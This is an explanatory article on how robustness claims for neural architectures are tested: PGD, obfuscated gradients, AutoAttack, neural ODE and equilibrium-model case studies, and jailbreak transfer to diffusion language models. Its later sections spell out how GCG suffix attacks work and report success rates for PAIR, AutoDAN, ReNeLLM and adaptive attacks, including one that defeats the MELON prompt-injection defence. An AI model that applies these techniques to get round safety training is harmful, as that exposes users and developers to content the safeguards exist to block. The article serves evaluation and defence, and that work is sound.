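# Adversarial robustness of neural architectures beyond the autoregressive Transformer

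## What is adversarial robustness, and which new architectures are in question?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model performs on the worst input an attacker can choose within stated limits. Ordinary test accuracy is an average over inputs that were not chosen to cause errors, so a model can score very well on it and still fail on nearly every input altered to make it fail. Researchers have known since about 2013 that image classifiers have this weakness, and the language models behind chatbots have it too.

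The meaning of a robustness figure depends heavily on the limits placed on the attacker. An attacker who may replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog will always change a classifier's answer, but without revealing a weakness in the classifier. Researchers therefore report robustness figures with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, how much of the model the attacker can see, and which parts of the input the attacker may alter. A network that appears robust under one threat model can appear fragile under another.

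Most tools for measuring robustness were developed for image classifiers and for language models that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all of those language models are Transformers, networks in which each position in a text draws directly on other positions through a learned weighting called attention. Newer designs generate text in a different order, store information about their input differently, or run the same layers many times. Some of them resist the standard attacks, but this alone does not show that they are robust, since the attacks may fail because they were designed for other kinds of models.

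### Small changes to an image

The cleanest version of the problem comes from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image but may not move any pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. That is eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, which a person barely notices. To train a robust network, Mądry and colleagues chose $\theta$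 to minimise the average of these worst-case losses.

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that raises the loss. The attacker then moves each pixel a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has strayed outside the allowed range, and repeats:

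$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ pulls the input back into the allowed range. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$.

To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much worse inputs. The conjecture depends on the model's gradients being useful for finding such inputs. When they aren't (obfuscated gradients), PGD can fail even though the network is easy to fool.

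The same paper shows how much measured robustness depends on the threat model. Its best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacker with full access to the network, and more than 64% against attackers without that access.

### Jailbreaks

Text has no natural counterpart to $\varepsilon$. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount, and someone attacking a chatbot has no reason to keep the prompt looking innocent. Instead, the limit is on which part of the text the attacker may write. The attacker's goal also differs. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

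*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formalizes this. The attacker starts with a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would refuse, transforms it into a jailbreak prompt $P_j$, and collects the response $R$. A judge then returns true or false for the pair $(R, P_{\text{harm}})$. The judge is not given $P_j$, because its wording may no longer reveal the original intent.

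There are too many possible prompts to test them all, so even a low attack success rate gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. The same is true for images, where PGD finds a bad input but not provably the worst one. The conjecture about PGD gives some reason to think that it comes close, but researchers have nothing comparable for prompts.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but may send many prompts and adapt each one to the previous reply. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the input on one model, often an open one with available gradients, and applies it to another. Xu and colleagues found that most published jailbreaks work in the black-box setting, using only the public chat window or programming interface.

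An adaptive attack is designed for the model or defence under test, with full knowledge of it. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. A gradient attack written for one architecture and run unchanged on another has access to every weight, but may still tell us very little about the second model's robustness.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box method and the attack that appears most often in this literature. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix of tokens chosen to make the model begin its answer with an affirmative phrase that restates the request. The attack doesn't specify the rest of the answer, but Zou and colleagues found that a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

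If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt including the suffix, and $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ is the affirmative opening of $H$ tokens, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

which is small when the opening is likely. One round of the search goes like this:

1. For each position in the suffix, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token there. The result has one entry per vocabulary item and estimates how the loss would change if that item stood in this place.
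2. Keep the $k$ most promising replacements for each position.
3. Make $B$ copies of the prompt. In each copy, replace one randomly chosen suffix token with a random pick from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all $B$ copies, compute the actual loss of each, and keep the copy with the lowest.

The attacker repeats this for a set number of rounds. The attacker uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then chooses among them by computing the actual loss. This matters because the gradient is a poor predictor of how the loss changes when one word replaces another. The choice of which positions to consider also makes a large difference. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, settles on one position in advance and tries replacements only there, whereas GCG considers every position in each round. In a test that required Vicuna, an open chat model, to output a given harmful string exactly,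 GCG succeeded on 88 of 100 strings and AutoPrompt on 25.

To find a suffix that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the loss over several prompts, adding a new prompt each time the current suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones. They optimised the suffix against three open models, and the resulting prompts also worked on commercial models that they could query but not inspect. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. These models date from 2023, and the figures don't describe any model on sale now. The results do show that an attack can transfer from one autoregressive Transformer to another without access to the second model's internals.

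### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its goal, as decided by a stated judge. The choice of judge can change the rate considerably. Early GCG work used a keyword rule, described in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), that counts an attack as successful if the output contains none of a list of phrases typical of refusals. This rule counts a page of gibberish as a success, and a fully compliant answer as a failure if it mentions that the activity is illegal. Counting gibberish as a success is a particular concern for new architectures, because a model running under unusual settings may well produce broken text.

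Three collections of harmful requests recur. AdvBench, released with GCG, contains strings for the model to reproduce and instructions for it to try to follow. GCG elicited 99 of 100 such behaviours from Vicuna. *HarmBench* (2024) was created because existing evaluations could not be compared, and its first release ran 18 attack methods against 33 language models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench's four functional categories (standard, contextual, copyright and multimodal) and its judge, a language-model classifier that agrees with human raters about as well as GPT-4 does. JailbreakBench is smaller, with ten behaviours in each of ten categories, and the evaluations that Robey reports use the open model Llama-3-70B as judge. Robey also compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three human experts,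 counting false positives and false negatives separately.

ASRs from these different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, and two papers on the same benchmark may still have used different judges. Xu and colleagues add that ASR doesn't show whether an attack works again on a second run, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses.

### How the two kinds of language model write

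"Modern language models are, by and large, autoregressive", writes Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*. An autoregressive model generates text left to right, each token conditioned on those before it. In symbols, the probability of a text of $L$ tokens is a product:

$$p(x) = p(x^1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})$$

An autoregressive Transformer computes probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. It cannot change a token after appending it, and each token can depend only on the tokens before it.

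A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked response and fills it in over several steps, using context on both sides of each masked token. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the reference design, an eight-billion-parameter model called LLaDA. It is still a Transformer, but each position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. In training, the developers mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and the network learns to predict the masked tokens from the rest. When they train it to follow instructions, they mask only tokens in the response.

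Generation reverses the hiding. In each denoising step the model predicts all masked tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the others again. Under the most common rule it keeps those to which it assigned the highest probability. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, the response has four tokens, and the model has four steps, so that it keeps one token per step. The run might go as follows, with □ for a masked position:

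| Step | Response before the step | Predictions for the masked positions | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ | It, is, is, Paris | Paris |
| 2 | □ □ □ Paris | The, city, is | is |
| 3 | □ □ is Paris | The, capital | capital |
| 4 | □ capital is Paris | The | The |

The first row of predictions makes no sense as a sentence because, within a step, the model predicts each position without using its predictions for the others. Two positions can therefore both come out as "is". Later steps fix this because the discarded predictions don't affect them, and the model predicts those positions again with more context. Real systems save time by keeping many tokens per step, which lowers quality somewhat.

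The model reads the prompt at every step but never masks or rewrites it. The tokens it has kept are also fixed. Once "Paris" is in the fourth position, for example, it stays there, and every later prediction has to be consistent with it. In the standard masked design, only masked positions can change, so the model does not keep revising the whole text as the word "diffusion" might suggest.

Some recent models can revise tokens they have already chosen. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) criticises the one-way change from mask to fixed token and adds a rule that replaces a token if the model later ranks a different one highest, with a probability above a set threshold. According to *Targeted Remasking* (2026), the rule skips prompt positions and the model normally freezes each block of text before starting the next, although Bie and colleagues also offer an optional mode that reopens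 earlier blocks. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma uses no masks. It begins with a block of 256 random tokens and can revise any of them until the block is complete, which takes at most 48 steps and about 12 on average (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). Results for one of these designs may not hold for another, because an early token influenced by an attacker is permanent in LLaDA but can still be revised in DiffusionGemma.

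### Three other families

A state-space model such as Mamba compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state, which it updates with each new token. Its memory use stays constant as the text grows, but it cannot recover information that the state has lost.

A looped model applies the same block of layers repeatedly, feeding the block's output back in as its input. The operator can therefore choose the model's depth when running it.

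A synchronising network is a recurrent network that goes through a series of internal updates, or ticks, while its input stays fixed. It computes its output from how the activity of its units moves together over those ticks.

### What is in use in late 2026

Diffusion language models are now sold commercially. The company Inception released Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) gives its list price as $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, and its speed as more than 1,000 tokens a second. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* names early customers in web browsing, tutoring, search and customer support. Dozens of enterprises had already put its predecessor, Mercury 2, into production, according to Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*. Some of these uses expose the model to text from strangers. A browsing agent, for example, reads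 whatever a web page's owner has put there.

Mercury and Google's Gemini Diffusion are available only through an interface, so outsiders can test them only as black boxes or with attacks transferred from other models. White-box work needs open weights, and more models with open weights are now available. LLaDA2.1 came out in February 2026 in versions with 16 and 100 billion parameters. DiffusionGemma followed in the summer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for any one token. Its developers made it by retraining Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, and it can still generate text left to right with only a modest loss of quality. This makes it easier for researchers to vary the way of generating while holding the weights constant.

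Open models also use state-space layers, but mostly in combination with attention layers. Raschka's late-2025 overview, *Beyond Standard LLMs*, lists IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 as hybrids of state-space and Transformer layers. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear use a closely related form of attention with a fixed-size state in three of every four layers, and ordinary attention in the fourth. MiniMax built one large model on such layers but returned to ordinary attention in the next because accuracy had suffered on reasoning and long conversations. A weakness found in a pure state-space model may be smaller in a hybrid, because the attention layers can still access the original text.

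Looped and synchronising networks are further from everyday use. Looped language models have been available as open research weights since 2025. The best-known synchronising network, Sakana AI's Continuous Thought Machine, is a research model from 2025.

### Why architecture might matter

One reason is that the architecture changes what an attacker can manipulate. With an autoregressive model, the attacker writes the prompt and, where the interface allows it, the first words of the answer. A masked diffusion model accepts a fixed token at any position in the response, because the network cannot distinguish a token it kept from one that someone else placed there. An attacker might also change the number of steps, the length of the response or the rule for keeping tokens. In the other families, the attacker might similarly target the state, the number of loops or the number of ticks.

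Researchers disagree about whether a realistic threat model should include such control. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that write part of the response in advance, because they want to measure the model's own behaviour. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts access to the denoising steps or to the mask positions as white-box. That classification fits a plain chat window, but it fits less well if a provider sells a text editor that fills gaps in a customer's draft, since every customer then decides where the masks go.

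The other reason is that the architecture changes what the attacker's gradient measures. For an autoregressive model, GCG's loss is exact. A single pass through the network gives the probability of each token in the affirmative opening, given the ones before it, and the product of these is the probability that the model will really produce that opening. A masked diffusion model can reach the same response by many routes, depending on which tokens it keeps when, and summing over all of them is impractical. Bie and colleagues call the log-likelihood of a sequence intractable for this reason and train with an approximation. What Nie and colleagues can compute is a bound. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$,

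$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid p) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\,r_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} -\log p_\theta(r^i \mid p, r_t)\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the response with each token masked with probability $t$. An attacker who puts the right-hand side into GCG has to estimate it from a sample of random maskings, and a different sample gives a different gradient. Most of those maskings would never occur in an actual run, in which the model chooses what to keep by its own confidence. The choice itself is a yes-or-no decision through which no gradient passes. So a suffix can lower this loss without making the harmful response any more likely, and when the attack then fails, the failure is weak evidence that the model is robust.

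## How is a claim of built-in robustness tested?

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker may have missed an input that fools the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while the designer has to show that none exists.

Claims of built-in robustness are particularly prone to this problem. The usual evidence is that a standard attack works less well on a new architecture than on the old one. Around 2020, researchers reported or expected such an advantage for three image architectures. In each case, a better attack or a fairer comparison removed most or all of it.

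### Obfuscated gradients and how to get round them

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which mislead the attacker's search. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Obfuscated gradients can arise from how a network computes, even if its designers didn't intend them. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes and give a remedy for each.

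A gradient is *shattered* when some part of the network is non-differentiable or numerically unstable, so that the gradient is missing or wrong. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, turned every pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the network forwards exactly as it is, but computes the gradient as if the blocked part were a similar smooth function, in this case a ramp instead of a step. If the blocked part $g$ merely cleans up the image, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker can ignore it on the way back:

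$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

BPDA's gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Thermometer encoding had 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack used in its original paper, but 0% under BPDA. Combined with adversarial training (training on attacked images), it had 80% accuracy under the original attack and 30% under BPDA, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieves alone.

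*Stochastic* gradients come from randomness in the model. Another of the nine defences switched off neurons at random on every run, so a gradient from one run described a network that would be different on the next. Here the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a method called Expectation over Transformation:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[f_r(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f_{r_j}(x)$$

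Here $f_r$ is the network under one draw $r$ of the randomness, and $k$ is the number of runs. Ten runs per step were enough to reduce accuracy to 0%. A third defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

Gradients can *vanish or explode* when a model feeds its output back in as input many times, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. The attacker can rework the problem so that the gradient never passes through the loop. Suppose the loop $g$ pulls each image towards a set of natural-looking ones. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ with $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, so that $h$ only produces images that the loop leaves unchanged, and then searches over $z$. Athalye and colleagues tried this on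 Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from a generative network. The attack would have beaten a perfect version of the loop, but the real loop was imprecise and altered the attacker's images. They then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time, and Defense-GAN is the defence they count as partly defeated.

Among the newer language models, the first two problems arise in masked diffusion models, and the third can arise in a looped model that repeats its block many times.

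### Signs that the attack is at fault

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the gradient must be leading the search astray.
- Success stays below 100% when the attacker may change the image without limit. Such an attacker could simply substitute another image, so any accuracy that remains is due to a poor search.
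- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries, finds bad inputs where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger allowed change doesn't bring more success.

These signs can miss cases, and inspecting the design cannot replace checking for them. *Obfuscated Gradients* associates the problem with non-differentiable parts, randomness and long loops. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) documents an extreme form of it in a network that has none of these features, with a fully differentiable front end and a shortcut connection.

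Tests for obfuscated gradients can also count in a model's favour. *Fluently Lying* (2026) tests an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in discrete pulses. White-box attacks had a strong effect and transferred attacks had almost none, the reverse of the usual pattern for obfuscated gradients. The tests did not yet include black-box attacks that query the model, so one important check is missing.

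### AutoAttack

PGD can fail on quite ordinary networks too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace this to its fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero. A network can reach this state simply by multiplying all its raw scores by a large constant, which doesn't change a single decision. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that ignores scale:

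$$\text{loss} = \frac{s_{\text{rival}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the raw score of the correct class and $s_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest score among the other classes, so the loss is positive when the network answers wrongly. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant factor doesn't change the loss.

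Croce and Hein's package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a new loss. FAB looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer. Square Attack is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% under the version with the new loss.

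Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so a package like AutoAttack cannot replace them. A poor result under AutoAttack is evidence of weakness in any model, but a good result is much weaker evidence of robustness when the model computes in a way that the package was not built for.

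### Neural ordinary differential equations

A residual network adds a correction to its internal state at each layer. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) replaces the layers with a continuous process. The network specifies how fast the state changes at each moment, and a numerical solver computes the final state. Earlier work had found such networks somewhat more robust than conventional ones, even without adversarial training.

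Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, tied together the two weight matrices in each block of a neural ODE so that, in a simplified linear version, the state can rotate but not grow. They proved the model stable, meaning that for any tolerance $\delta$ there is a radius $\epsilon$ such that two inputs that start within $\epsilon$ of each other stay within $\delta$, however long the process runs. The theorem does not establish that this radius is as large as the change an attacker may make, or that a shift of $\delta$ is too small to alter the classification.

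The experimental results looked excellent at first. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a small residual network with a stabilised ODE block as its first layer and standard training, and for a similar network without the block but with adversarial training.

| Attack ($\epsilon = 0.031$) | With ODE block, ordinary training | Without ODE block, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.57% | 76.29% |
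| PGD, 20 steps | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| CW (white-box, different loss) | 0% | 39.77% |
| SPSA (no gradients) | 11.68% | 65.97% |

CW compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes instead of using cross-entropy, and SPSA uses only the model's outputs. SPSA is weaker than PGD against the adversarially trained network, as expected, since it has less access to the model. But it is far stronger than PGD against the ODE network, which is one of the warning signs above.

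Huang and colleagues traced most of the apparent robustness to the use of an adaptive numerical solver, which disturbed the gradient. Some solvers advance in steps of fixed length, while adaptive solvers choose each step from an estimate of their own error, so their steps vary slightly with the input. With a larger network, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 71.20% with an adaptive solver and 0% with both fixed-step solvers. A plain neural ODE without the stability constraint showed the same pattern, at 42.69% and 0%. The researchers trained a separate network for each solver, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the solver's effect, but the CW and SPSA results support the same conclusion.

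A different evaluation error inflated the reported robustness of a later neural ODE. Its designers placed an ODE layer on top of an adversarially trained network and reported 57.76% accuracy under attack, against 53.69% without the layer. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found that part of the evaluation had run AutoAttack on the original network and transferred the resulting images to the network with the ODE layer. By default, AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when it fails, so most of the transferred images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues instead transferred images altered to raise the loss as far as possible, whether or not they had fooled the original network. Accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% they measured without the ODE layer. They also re-tested eight other defences that adapt their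 computation to each input, and found that the original evaluations had overstated the robustness of all eight.

### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model is similar to a looped model run until its state stops changing. It applies one layer repeatedly, $z_n = f_\theta(z_{n-1}; x)$, and its answer depends on the fixed point $z^*$ at which $z^* = f_\theta(z^*; x)$. In practice, a solver finds $z^*$ faster than repeatedly applying the layer would. Researchers expected these models to be robust because a fixed point can act as an attractor, to which nearby states return. But an attractor corrects disturbances to the state only while the input $x$ stays the same, and an attacker changes $x$, which moves the fixed point.

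Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found that ten steps of PGD reduced an ordinarily trained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.53% to zero. One adversarially trained model seemed too robust, scoring 78.24% on clean images and 79.97% on attacked ones, and a thousand steps of PGD made no real difference. The attack computed its gradient with a formula that is exact only at the fixed point, which this model's solver, limited to eight iterations, never came close to reaching. When Yang and colleagues took the gradient through a few unrolled iterations, accuracy fell to 37.07%. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, reduced it to 5.95%.

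Convergence alone doesn't make the standard attack reliable, because the usual gradient depends only on the final state. In a model with a much larger iteration budget, stopping early and reading an intermediate state therefore appeared to be a good defence, with 75.25% accuracy under the standard attack. When Yang and colleagues estimated gradients at the intermediate states, accuracy dropped to 12.44%.

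They used these stronger attacks to compare equilibrium models with conventional networks of the same size, all adversarially trained. The equilibrium models averaged their intermediate states, the best defence they found.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Equilibrium model, large | 10 million | 47.12% | 48.37% |
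| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Equilibrium model, extra large | 48 million | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Yang and colleagues describe the equilibrium and conventional networks as on par in robustness. The larger equilibrium model appears to be ahead under AutoAttack, but ten steps of PGD found more of its errors. When each network is scored by whichever attack lowers its accuracy more, both equilibrium models are slightly behind. AutoAttack was stronger than PGD against the two conventional networks but weaker against the two equilibrium models, so a comparison using AutoAttack alone would have favoured the equilibrium models.

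Equilibrium models may still be useful for robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that these models become more robust than strong conventional baselines when training also regulates their intermediate states. Equilibrium models do not have this robustness by default, because it comes from training designed for the architecture.

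### Vision Transformers and convolutional networks

The claim that Transformers are more robust image classifiers than convolutional networks failed for another reason. The attacks worked, but the networks being compared differed in much more than architecture. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier studies compared a convolutional network of about 25 million parameters with a Transformer of 86 million, and had trained the two on different data and for different lengths of time.

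Bai and colleagues chose a Transformer (DeiT-S) and a convolutional network (ResNet-50) of similar size, with 76.8% and 76.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. After adversarial training, the Transformer kept 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and the convolutional network 26.41%. They then changed only the convolutional network's activation function, the simple nonlinear function inside each layer. They replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, a smooth alternative that Transformers normally use, and the convolutional network's accuracy under attack rose to 35.51%.

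Another attack pasted small textured patches over at most a tenth of the image. Here neither network had adversarial training, and the Transformer's accuracy was 47.7%, compared with 19.7% for the convolutional network. But the Transformer had been trained with heavy data augmentation, such as pasting parts of one picture into another. When the convolutional network was trained with two of the same augmentations, its accuracy rose to 52.4%.

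Matching the recipes is hard because each architecture needs training that suits it. When Bai and colleagues trained the Transformer with the convolutional network's recipe, its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell by 8.4 points, and when they gave the convolutional network the Transformer's optimiser, adversarial training collapsed. Using one recipe for both may therefore bias the comparison towards the architecture it suits.

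The Transformer did keep an advantage on unusual images that had not been attacked, which Bai and colleagues attributed to its attention-based design. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, then matched or beat Transformers on such images with purely convolutional networks, after changes such as larger filters and fewer activation layers. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found that neither architecture was clearly more robust.

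### Adaptive attacks on language models

Work on language models has repeated many of these mistakes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden by an outsider in text the model reads, such as a web page). The designers had mostly used fixed lists of old attack prompts or run GCG without adapting it to the defence, and most reported attack success rates (ASR) near zero. Nasr and colleagues achieved an ASR above 90% against most of the twelve.

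The attacks by Nasr and colleagues all use a loop in which the attacker tries out prompts, scores the results and uses the best to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model proposes the prompts and learns from the scores by reinforcement learning. Another uses evolutionary search, a third uses gradients, and the last relied on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed, and they checked the successes by hand to rule out attacks that had only fooled the judge. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a defence that adds protective training, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Every attempt on HarmBench succeeded against Circuit Breakers, another defence of this kind. The most resistant of the filters they tested still let through 71% of attacks.

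Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker knows how a defence works, as happened with MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know this. When the attacker did, the search found inputs that took effect only in the run with the user's request, and the success rate rose to 95%.

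Gradient attacks are also much less reliable on text than on images. GCG needs 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to optimise a 20-token suffix. Nasr and colleagues still consider such methods unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text. Their automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A failed GCG run is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even for an ordinary autoregressive model.

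Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they ask whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much effort it takes. They accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers, and a provider may reasonably care about the effort an attack requires. Their tests covered defences added to existing models, not new architectures. But an attacker can study and work around an architectural feature that blocks a standard attack, just as they can with an added defence.

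Each architecture therefore needs an attack written for it. For a gradient attack, the tester has to differentiate the computation the model actually performs, or a deliberate substitute for it, and then check that a lower loss brings the attacker closer to the goal. The tester should also run at least one strong attack without gradients and judge the model by its worst result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) follows this practice for a partly discrete image network. It acknowledges that the design obfuscates gradients, and it reports the lowest accuracy under attacks with several substitute gradients and Square Attack.

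No general procedure would save testers this work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, found none that covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems together. Much of the effort goes into preparation. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they studied as evaluating them. A new architecture released without code or weights may therefore go a long time without a proper test.

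## Do jailbreaks written for autoregressive models work on diffusion language models?

Some do, but the same attack can succeed on two in five requests with one diffusion language model and on almost none with another. The published figures give only weak support to some researchers' proposal that repeated denoising gives these models built-in protection against older jailbreaks by moving responses back towards refusal.

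Three attacks recur in the experiments, and each changes only the prompt. PAIR uses a second language model to repeatedly rewrite the harmful request, based on the target model's replies and a judge's scores. AutoDAN starts from hand-written jailbreaks and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which recombines the most promising versions. ReNeLLM rewords the request and then places it inside a larger task that looks harmless.

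### Direct transfer

*Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often these attacks succeed, without modification, on four diffusion models with seven or eight billion parameters. LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA with further preference training. Dream's developers started from the weights of an autoregressive model and retrained them for diffusion. MMaDA handles images as well as text. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on HarmBench, as judged by the benchmark's own classifier.

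| Attack | LLaDA-Instruct | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-Instruct | MMaDA-MixCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 17.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| AutoDAN | 11.5% | 12.5% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 43.6% | 41.4% | 1.5% | 40.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 34.2% | 38.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |

PAIR succeeded more than twice as often as plain requests on the two LLaDA models but barely worked on Dream. AutoDAN did worse than plain requests on three of the four models. On MMaDA, plain harmful requests succeeded 29% of the time, far more often than AutoDAN or ReNeLLM. A model with that rate is not especially cautious, so the longer prompts probably failed because it couldn't process them.

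Gan and colleagues call the resistance of diffusion models "neither uniform nor absolute". All four models generate text by masked denoising, so denoising alone can't explain why PAIR works on LLaDA and fails on Dream. Differences in training may explain the difference in results.

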